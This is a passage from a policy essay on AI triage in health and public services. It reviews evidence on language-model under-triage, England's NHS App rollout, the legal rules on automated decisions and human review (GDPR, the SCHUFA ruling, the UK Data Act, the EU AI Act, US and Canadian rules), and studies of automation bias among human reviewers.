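Another *Science* study, from April 2026, was closer to triage. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, gave a model real cases that the hospital's emergency department had already treated, and graded its diagnoses at three points, starting with what was known at triage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's o1 and recommends treating such models as an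 aid until someone has tested them on new patients.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who chatted with Google's AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. This is encouraging, but clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, so AMIE didn't have to do the hardest part of triage. And with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

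Much of the evidence on AI triage comes from hospitals. Alamoudi and colleagues' viewpoint cites a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, of which 19 used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals and none used any from general practice. The viewpoint gives typical ranking scores of 0.82 to 0.94, where 0.94 means that the software ranks a randomly chosen urgent patient above a randomly chosen non-urgent one 94% of the time. Wong and Wong used DeepSeek to build an emergency triage aid that looks up guidelines and similar past cases, and they evaluated it retrospectively. Such a test measures the software's answers, but a trial with nurses would also show whether they follow the good answers and reject the bad ones.

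Three other works report how often systems under-triage:

- Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. They put 60 written cases to it under 16 variations each, which gave 960 responses, and three physicians set the correct answers.
- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer models on questions about breathing problems.
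- Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies that followed real patients outside hospital wards and found four. All four tested fixed rules or decision trees, and three compared the tool's advice with a clinician's.

| System | Tested on | Person in the process | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (language model) | Written cases of severe asthma and a diabetic emergency | None | 33 of 64 responses (52%) |
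| ChatGPT Health | Written cases of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke | None | 0 of 128 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 (language model) | High-risk breathing scenarios | None | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (language model) | The same scenarios | None | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Grok 4.1 (language model) | The same scenarios | None | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Omaolo, Finland (rules) | Walk-in patients | Nurse assessed the same patients | 151 of 877 (17%) |
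| Prototype symptom checker, Canada (rules) | Emergency and primary care patients | Physician assessed the same patients | 9 of 581 (2%) |
| "Should I see a doctor?" app, Netherlands (rules) | Out-of-hours patients | Phone nurse assessed the same patients | 14 of 126 (11%) |

The percentages can't be compared directly because the language-model rows count only serious cases, while the last three rows include everyone, most of whom could not have been badly under-triaged. The studies' definitions also vary. The Finnish researchers counted 97.6% of Omaolo's results as safe, even though it under-triaged 17%, because they called a result unsafe only when a nurse thought the case urgent and the tool advised non-urgent care or self-care. They reviewed the 21 critical cases individually and found that none had compromised a patient's safety. The Canadian team counted only missed urgent cases that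 could have caused harm.

ChatGPT Health's 52% also needs careful interpretation, because the 64 responses come from only two medical scenarios and do not represent emergencies in general. Including the four textbook emergencies lowers the rate to 17%, but a different mix of illnesses would change it again. Testers also required the tool to choose one of four urgency levels, whereas in ordinary use it might have given a less definite answer.

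The same test weakens the claim that software is immune to persuasion. In borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms. The share of recommendations that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the sample was too small to rule out a meaningful one. Because a language model reads the patient's own account, the way a person describes their symptoms can again affect the recommendation.

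Smart Triage, made by Rapid Health, is the closest English general practice has come to testing a system that sorts patients alone. The Groves Medical Centre, on the edge of London, adopted it in October 2023. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* (2024) describes the system as AI-powered and autonomous, and reports on an independent, NHS-funded evaluation. According to Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App*, average appointment waits fell from 11 days to 3, and practices received 47% fewer calls at peak hours.

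Those are big improvements for patients, and they support the argument from delay. They are weak evidence of accuracy, since a practice could achieve all of them while the software booked some urgent patients into routine slots. None of the four studies in Alamoudi and colleagues' review took place in England or directly measured harm to patients.

### The NHS App

England is about to use AI triage on a much larger scale. NHS England is adding a tool called My NHS GP to the NHS App, the health service's official phone app, which three in four people in England have (Clow and Hope, 2026, *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*). The tool asks about a patient's symptoms, adapts its questions to the answers, and directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, a hospital emergency department (A&E), a community service or self-care. NHS England plans for it to reach more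 than 200,000 patients within the first 12 months and all users of the app by April 2028, according to *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*.

The announcement rests on a trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice group with 23,000 patients, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. Pulse notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand just moved online, or whether the practice's overall workload fell. A phone queue gets shorter when people type their requests instead, whoever sorts them afterwards. At Hassengate Medical Centre in Essex, clinicians reviewed every request themselves and calls fell by 25%, according to Think Digital Partners' *AI cloud and CMS how digital tools are rewiring UK healthcare* (2025). The two figures measure slightly different things, but they are close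 enough to suggest that much of the gain in Sussex may have come from opening an online route.

HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes how the tool in the Sussex trial wrote a summary, a clinician reviewed it, and the practice then contacted the patient by phone or text, so this trial did not test the software alone either. The national plan is less clear. NHS England states that the tool "either directs [patients] to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. A patient directed to a pharmacy might therefore go there without any clinician seeing the case. Clow and Hope, writing for the NHS in May 2026, said the triage technology would include clinical review. But in their illustrative prototype, a man with a four-week cough answers some questions and gets a referral for tests within minutes, which leaves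 little time for a clinician to review his answers.

The announcement promises that patients can still contact their practice by traditional methods. It sets no conditions, so a patient who dislikes the app has the same right to do this as one without a phone. Clow and Hope call non-digital services essential for people who lack access to digital tools or confidence in them. Many will want the choice, since only 49% of the public told the Health Foundation, a think tank, that they would be willing to use My NHS GP.

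The promise covers how patients make contact, but not who or what will sort them afterwards. In a research project at the same Sussex practice, the University of Oxford is evaluating an AI triage system until August 2027. This may or may not be the tool in the national pilot. Patients who cannot use the app get help from a trained receptionist, who goes through the system for them, so the software still assesses their symptoms even though they have reached a person. In this project a clinical team receives the result, so the software does not make the final decision. An executive at Visiba, which supplies the triage software, said the work might later make it possible to automate some clinical pathways safely.

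Under the plan for the NHS App, patients who distrust its advice can still ring their practice, so the app is not the only triage. But ringing protects them only if they suspect a mistake and get through, and getting through depends on practices keeping enough staff on the phones after most requests have moved online.

### From accurate on average to safe alone

A system that makes fewer errors than the staff might still be unsafe on its own, because its error rate can be low on average but high for a particular group.

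Software that misses 5% of urgent callers can miss every member of a group that makes up 5% or less of those callers. On the phone line, a 5% miss rate means 100 people a year. The rate would be the same whether they were 100 unrelated cases or everyone who rang with a severe asthma attack.

ChatGPT Health came close to the second pattern. It under-triaged the life-threatening asthma emergency in 28 of 32 responses, and often explained away warning signs it had just identified. It was correct on 66% of the 480 responses to cases with a single right answer, and getting every asthma response right would have raised that only to 72%. Severe asthma is much rarer among ordinary patients, so the same failure there would lower the average too little to notice.

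Nurses have blind spots too, but a caller whose symptoms one nurse underestimates can ring back and reach another, while the software will repeat its mistake. If one system handled all 8.3 million monthly requests in England and misjudged a set of symptoms that appears in one of every 10,000, it would give 830 people the wrong advice every month.

Defenders of sorting alone have two good replies. The first is that one correction to the software fixes a shared error for every future caller, whereas retraining thousands of nurses takes years. Models are also improving quickly, and ChatGPT-5.5's 8% on high-risk breathing cases suggests that the asthma problem may already be smaller. The second is that the total number of people failed matters most. If the nurses' phone line fails 197 people and the software fails 100, then 97 more people get help with the software, even if all 100 have asthma.

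That last reply isn't decisive, because the service can combine the nurses and the software. Suppose that 3,000 of the callers rated non-urgent mention trouble breathing, and that all 100 missed emergencies are among them. If a rule sent those callers to a nurse, nurses would take 30 calls for each emergency found, compared with 163 under a lower threshold. But the manager can write that rule only after someone discovers that the software gets asthma wrong.

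## The case for a guaranteed human, and the law behind it

AI triage without staff may well help more people than the staff it replaces. Someone can accept this and still want a guaranteed human, because several arguments for one have little to do with the average error rate. They concern what a person can notice, who is accountable for a result, who can use the service at all, and how far a public body may commit itself in advance. A fair test of each argument is whether a better system could address the concern without a human.

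### Noticing what the form never asked

A man rings his council about rent arrears. Whenever the housing officer mentions money, he goes quiet and someone behind him answers. An alert officer would ask whether he is free to talk and offer to ring him at work. Software that works from the arrears form would rank him by the size of his debt, because the form has no question about threats at home.

The loss grows over time, because officers who no longer speak to callers stop learning which questions are missing from the form. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that AI can distance public servants from society by reducing their direct contact with the people who use a service.

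This argument is strong against fixed questionnaires but gets weaker as systems improve. A conversational system can follow up an odd answer, and a speech model could flag the second voice. An officer with a script and four minutes per call may also pick up little that the form leaves out. There is still a case for using both, because a person who hears the caller has information that the software lacked. The two are therefore less likely to miss the same people, even if the person is less accurate overall. That benefit disappears if the officer only reads the software's summary.

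### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

A widow who learns that she is 212th in line for a flat may want to know why, and may also want somebody to be responsible if the ranking is wrong. These demands often go together in debate, but software can provide an explanation much better than it can take responsibility.

Software can sometimes give better reasons than staff. A points table can show an applicant that she got ten points for overcrowding and none for damp, whereas an officer can hide a prejudice behind a plausible explanation. Learned models are harder to explain, and a language model can write a fluent reason that played no part in producing the score. But designers can choose a readable model, and the demand for reasons is mainly an argument for doing so. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a small model that ranks households for humanitarian aid and has weights that staff can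 read directly, although nobody has yet trained it on real data.

Responsibility is harder to automate. A scoring model, however accurate, cannot appear before a tribunal, pay a penalty or lose a post, as an official can. But one official can answer for a system that rates 100,000 callers, much as a hospital's medical director answers for wards she rarely visits. Accountability is therefore a reason to have a named person with the power to change or stop the system, but not to have a human decide every case. It is also a reason not to rely on a nurse who may only press "approve", since she would take the blame for results she could not alter.

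### People who cannot use the system

Some people never receive a triage score because they can't complete the call. A deaf man can't hear the voice menu, or a woman with dementia becomes confused at the third question. An error rate calculated from completed calls leaves both of them out.

Better systems would shrink this group. Software that works in forty languages could serve a Somali speaker better than a receptionist who speaks only English. But better systems are unlikely to eliminate the group, because some people cannot manage any automated service and others will not use one. The OECD cites research in which people seeking a specific service, such as elderly care or help with housing, generally wanted a choice about whether AI took part in the decision. People who prefer a human have a weaker claim to one than people who cannot use an automated service, because the staff time they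 use is taken from someone else's care.

The argument from access requires a service to offer another way in, which it can do without changing who does the triage. At the Sussex practice group, for example, a receptionist can go through the triage system on a patient's behalf.

### Discretion that a rule cannot replace

The remaining argument comes from administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. When a statute leaves a choice to an official, the official may adopt a policy so that similar cases get similar results, but may not apply it so rigidly that nobody's circumstances could ever make a difference. English lawyers call that mistake fettering a discretion.

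The leading English case is British Oxygen v Board of Trade, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, but received no grant for them. The judges upheld the refusal. They held that a department with many applications could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided it was still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

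Triage software without an override applies a policy with no official available to consider an applicant's new argument. A language model could perhaps read the argument and move the applicant up, but this probably would not satisfy the doctrine, because Parliament gave the choice to an official. Of the four arguments for a guaranteed human, this one depends least on how good the software is.

The rule against fettering discretion applies only where the statute leaves officials a choice. Australia's aged care department read its Act and Rules as leaving none, which is why both the Ombudsman's recommendation and the override bill would change the law itself.

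### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known right to a human is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers simple points tables as well as machine learning, as long as they process personal data.

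The article allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Public services will mostly need authorisation by law. If the decision uses health data, they also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A service might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for her data. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders,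 not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

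In the same judgment, the CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. The court also held that when a national law authorises automated decisions, its safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and challenge the decision. Article 22 spells out those rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent. The court extended them to decisions authorised by law by relying on a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the regulation.

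The ruling has limits. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks did. The court did not say what would follow if staff departed from the score in one case out of five. Article 22 also guarantees human intervention only after the decision, so it does not require that a nurse be able to correct a score before the text message goes out.

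The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. By March 2026, a first compromise text among member states no longer included this change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments agreed on their position in October. The European Parliament should have its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Article 22 remains as it is until governments and Parliament agree on a law.

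### Britain's change from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox calls this a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A public body may now leave many significant decisions entirely to software. If it does, it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

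Before the bill became law, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that it removed the existing right for all decisions except those using "special category" data. These data include ethnic origin and health information, such as a caller's symptoms, so the exception is important for triage. To let software alone make significant decisions from a caller's symptoms, a health line needs the caller's explicit consent to its use of all the personal data involved. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. The usual ground for using patients' data, that their care requires it, is not enough. A housing office that ranks people by income and time on the list does not face these restrictions, but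 one that gives points for medical need probably does.

These rules apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The Act does not define that phrase, beyond requiring organisations to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases count as meaningful, and could in principle decide that a nurse with an "approve" button is enough. Under the same section, a decision by the intelligence services is already not "entirely automated" if a human merely had the opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

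London's councils have stricter advice. *Humans in the lead* (2026), which LOTI, the capital's local government innovation body, produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, says human review should be timely, meaningful and competent. But the *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

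### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how organisations design and use systems, so it applies whether or not software alone made a decision. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 5(a), which Nowak quotes as the legal anchor for AllotNet, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, fire or ambulance crews, or triage patients in emergency healthcare.

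Under Article 14, providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A ban like Australia's on overriding the system would be hard to reconcile with these articles.

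But the Act does not require anyone to check each case. A supervisor who watches the phone line's 270 results a day might be enough to comply. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm each match separately, but it has no such rule for triage. It also gives callers no right to speak to the supervisor. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that affect them significantly, which may help them complain.

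The definition of AI leaves another gap, because a recital excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A committee's points table would therefore fall outside the Act, even if nobody could override it. Australia's home-care algorithm, which combines written rules with weights fitted to past assessments, would be a borderline case. Point 5(a) refers to eligibility, so an office could also argue that it doesn't cover software that only ranks eligible applicants.

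The oversight duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* records that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026.

### American rules and Canada's four levels

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came closer to guaranteeing a human than any of these laws, but it never had legal force. One of its five principles, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person where appropriate, and to reach someone quickly when the system fails or makes a mistake. For time-critical systems, including important parts of healthcare, it said that person should be available immediately, in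 some cases before any harm occurs.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, set binding rules for federal agencies in its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights, health or access to important services. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the staff who use them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

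The OMB rules are binding, unlike the Blueprint, but they guarantee less. OMB's 2024 memorandum required agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable, but the 2025 version dropped this requirement. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the minimum requirements for a particular system. The rules apply only to federal agencies, so they would cover a phone line for veterans' hospitals but not a county's 911 centre.

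Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. A federal department answers a questionnaire about its planned system, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. These range from level I, where the effects are minor, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and permanent. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also covers rule-based systems, which the EU AI Act largely leaves out.

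Grading lets staff stop checking bus-pass renewals and spend more time on applications where a mistake could ruin someone. Its weakness is that it assigns one level to the whole system. A system whose typical mistake causes a week's inconvenience may be graded level II even if one applicant in 10,000 suffers permanent harm. That applicant, like everyone else, has to seek recourse after the decision.

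### A caller in the slow queue

Suppose a woman rings the public health line with a painful, swollen calf. The software gives her a low score and puts her in a queue for a nurse to ring back within two days. She has a blood clot that could travel to her lungs. Nobody has refused her anything, so it is not obvious that anyone has made a decision about her.

Nowak's rule for humanitarian aid relies on a similar distinction. The system may build a queue for a person to review, but it may not reject anyone. This works as long as staff can reach everyone in the queue in time. If 60 low-priority callers join each day and nurses have time for 50, the queue grows by 300 people in a month. A new caller then waits about six days longer, which can be as harmful as a rejection for someone with a blood clot.

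The answers below assume that no one looks at her case before the nurse rings.

| Law | Is the low-priority rating a decision about her? | What human involvement can she expect? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably, if the delay affects her significantly | Human intervention on request, if an exception makes the automation lawful at all |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, on the regulator's draft reading | The same, with a stricter test because her symptoms are health data |
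| EU AI Act | It need not be, if the line counts as emergency triage | From December 2027, an overseer able to reverse ratings, but no right to reach that person |
| OMB memorandum | Probably, if a federal agency runs the line | Timely review and appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Canada's directive | Probably, if a federal department runs the line | A human final decision at levels III and IV |

*What is ADM*, draft guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a system that predicts patients' risk levels and triages them on that basis. The ICO classes this as automated decision-making when there is no meaningful human involvement. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* uses that term only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the example implies that a place in a queue can be significant enough. The ICO also proposes a broad definition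 of "decision", according to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

By the time the nurse rings, the two days' wait has already taken effect, and no human chose it. The service could argue that the queue only prepares for the nurse's decision. In the SCHUFA case, the court refused to treat a score as merely preparatory because it feared that organisations would get round Article 22. Its reasoning concerned a score that one company produced and another used, and the judgment does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit. Still, the comparison is close if nurses almost always follow the software's order.

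Significance is harder to judge. A two-day wait matters little for someone with a pulled muscle but may kill someone with a clot, and the service doesn't know which of them is waiting. If significance depended on each caller's outcome, the service could learn only afterwards which ratings had needed safeguards. It makes more sense to judge significance by what the delay could do to the kinds of people who end up in that queue.

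Even with a favourable answer, her rights may not help her in time. The GDPR gives organisations up to a month to respond to a request under Article 22, about fifteen times as long as her wait. She would also have to suspect that the rating was wrong before asking. Of the laws in the table, only Canada's directive could guarantee a human decision without a request from her, and only if the department placed the system at level III or IV.

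### Equality duties and the Warwick study

British equality law can require a human route whether or not a rating counts as a decision. Warwick Law in the Community's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Local Authority 'Front Door' Triage Services* (2025) applies that law to the systems that answer residents' first contact with a council. For the study, the university law clinic sent freedom of information requests to 14 councils in and around the West Midlands.

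Birmingham, Stoke-on-Trent and Worcestershire were using AI or automated voice systems to direct callers. Wolverhampton was preparing a chatbot, and Telford and Wrekin used a virtual assistant that it said was not AI. Five councils reported no current use, and four gave no usable answer. Most of the systems in the study sort people by topic, sending one caller to council tax and another to social care, which is simpler than rating urgency. But a caller who says "council tax" when the real problem is an eviction may not reach the housing team.

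Access to a person varied by area. Worcestershire's callers could ask the chatbot for a human operator, and people still answered the phones in Wolverhampton. Birmingham, which receives about 2.5 million calls a year, did not explain when it would transfer a resident with complex needs to a person. Neither Birmingham nor Wolverhampton supplied a data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation assesses the risks of high-risk data processing before starting it.

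Three sections of the Equality Act 2010 bear on these systems:

- Section 19 prohibits indirect discrimination, which means applying the same practice to everyone when it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The clinic gives the example of Aston, a part of Birmingham where 14% of people speak little or no English. A phone system that understands only English could disadvantage people of some national origins.
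- Section 20 requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people. For a caller who cannot follow a voice menu because of a brain injury, a direct line to a person may be one.
- Section 149 requires public authorities to have due regard to equality when they make decisions and set policies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

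Section 20 comes closest to guaranteeing a human, but it covers only disabled people, and only where providing a human is a reasonable adjustment. A council could answer a claim under section 19 by adding languages to its software. Section 149 might require the council to find out who gives up on the voice menu, but it doesn't specify what the council must do for them.

The clinic acknowledges that evidence of direct discrimination is limited. Its requests showed which systems councils had but little about what happened to the people who used them, so the study cannot show that any resident lost help because of AI. The study also shows how hard it would be for an outsider to find out, since several councils did not confirm whether they told residents that AI was involved. The clinic recommends campaigning for a guaranteed right to human review of automated decisions in all council services.

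## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

A law requiring human review protects people only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people mostly fail to notice. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made by software alone, fourteen relied on staff discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cited evidence that people could do the checking.

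In the studies Green draws on, people trusted bad results and rejected good ones. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, typically to detain people whose scores supported release. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The evidence on judges applies only partly to triage, because a judge who overrides a score out of caution takes away someone's freedom, while a nurse who does so usually only adds a phone call to the service's work.

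Green also objects that requiring a reviewer makes faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about errors by pointing to the reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm. Green argues that officials who trust an algorithm only if staff override it often should improve it or stop using it.

The reviewer may also take the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest operator takes the blame that might otherwise reach whoever designed or bought the system. Longo expects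 this to happen wherever an organisation has not assigned responsibility to particular roles in advance.

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to write a justification showing that the algorithm suits the task. If the plan relied on staff to check results, the agency would also need evidence that such checks work and that staff decide better with the algorithm than without it. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This could stop a bad system from reaching callers, but it would not help a caller whom an approved system rates wrongly.

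### How a reviewer comes to agree

Automation bias can build up in steps. If a nurse checks 100 of the phone line's non-urgent callers a day, and one in 883 is actually urgent, she will come across a missed emergency about once every nine working days. Because agreeing with the software is almost always right, reading each full transcript may soon seem like wasted effort, and she may start reading only the summary.

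She then starts from the score and asks whether anything in the summary justifies changing a 35, rather than how urgent the caller is. Vague symptoms rarely justify a change. Green cites experiments in which people unknowingly gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised.

A long queue strengthens both habits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice.

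Disagreeing with the system is also harder for a reviewer than agreeing. She can agree with one click, but disagreeing may mean writing a reason, finding a supervisor and defending herself if the caller turns out to be fine. Australia's aged care department created a similar imbalance when it planned to raise improper overrides with assessors' employers.

Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations can make people trust a wrong result more if the reason given is plausible. Green sees more promise in having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's score. Some people make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and ignore a system after seeing it fail, even when it is more accurate than they are.

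Green thinks better design can help only to a limited extent. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one unaided.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence in favour of reviewers. In August 2016 the county's child-welfare hotline began showing its staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. A statistical model trained on the county's records estimated how likely the children were to go into foster care or be the subject of another report, and produced the score from that. Staff then decided whether to send an investigator.

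A software fault made some live database queries return zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score, though most of the errors were small. The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how staff responded to wrong scores about real children, which no trial could ethically have tested. They recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did up to December 2017.

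Staff corrected many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the investigated families whose true score was higher and for 15% of the other investigated families, which suggests that staff had recognised real need.

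Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The highest foster-care scores came with a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases. They investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly received this label, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. Some of the mislabelled families may have needed a visit for other reasons. Below the top band of scores, staff treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

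These results do not show that staff knew a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history, so they could reach the right decision without paying much attention to the score. They investigated the truly highest-risk cases at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, which helps a child at risk as much as spotting the error would.

But staff can correct individual cases without finding the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might instead have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

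The study's main weaknesses are that it was not a randomised trial and that its "true" score was only what the model would have produced without the fault, which could also be wrong about a child. The county has since fixed the fault. The staff in the study had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived, so newer colleagues might do worse, which is part of the wider problem of skills being lost over time.

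### Racial gaps with and without staff

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues concluded that, if the algorithm had decided alone at the same hotline, it would have produced a wider racial gap in investigations than staff did. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

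| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff who see the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held after the data were corrected, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the original data, the algorithm alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the algorithm was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think nobody can tell from these data which is more accurate. They also object to judging staff by how well they predict the outcomes the algorithm was designed to predict, because staff have other aims too.

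The hypothetical rule in the table would have investigated every child in the high-risk band, or 58% of all the children, which is a larger share than staff investigated in either racial group. That larger volume may account for some of the extra gap in percentage points. The relative gap was still smaller under staff, with Black children 16% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 36% under the rule. A smaller gap benefits families who would otherwise face an unnecessary investigation, but it does not show that staff were right about any particular child.

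### Spanish police and the 95% figure

Spain has had much less success with human checks. Its police use VioGén, a rule-based system, to assess whether a woman who has reported a violent partner is likely to suffer further violence. An officer enters her answers to a set of questions, and the software rates her risk from none to extreme. The rating affects her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

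Officers may raise the rating by hand if they think the danger is greater. This kind of override does the least harm when it is wrong, yet officers kept the software's rating in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch traces that figure to a 2014 study. Eticas, a group that examines algorithms, also uses it in its outside audit, *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022). The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials were still giving about the same figure ten years later.

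Outcomes suggest that officers missed some of the system's mistakes. According to the interior ministry's figures, about 14% of women whom the system rated as low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those rated as negligible risk. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of these two ratings. The 95% agreement rate alone does not prove that officers missed mistakes, because it would be the same if the formula were right 95% of the time and officers corrected every error.

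The 55 deaths do not by themselves show that the formula ranks danger badly. In October 2026 only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating, according to *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026). If nearly all women are in the lower categories, many of those who die will come from these categories even when the formula ranks danger well. But the deaths do show how much depends on an officer who can spot the low-rated women who are in serious danger.

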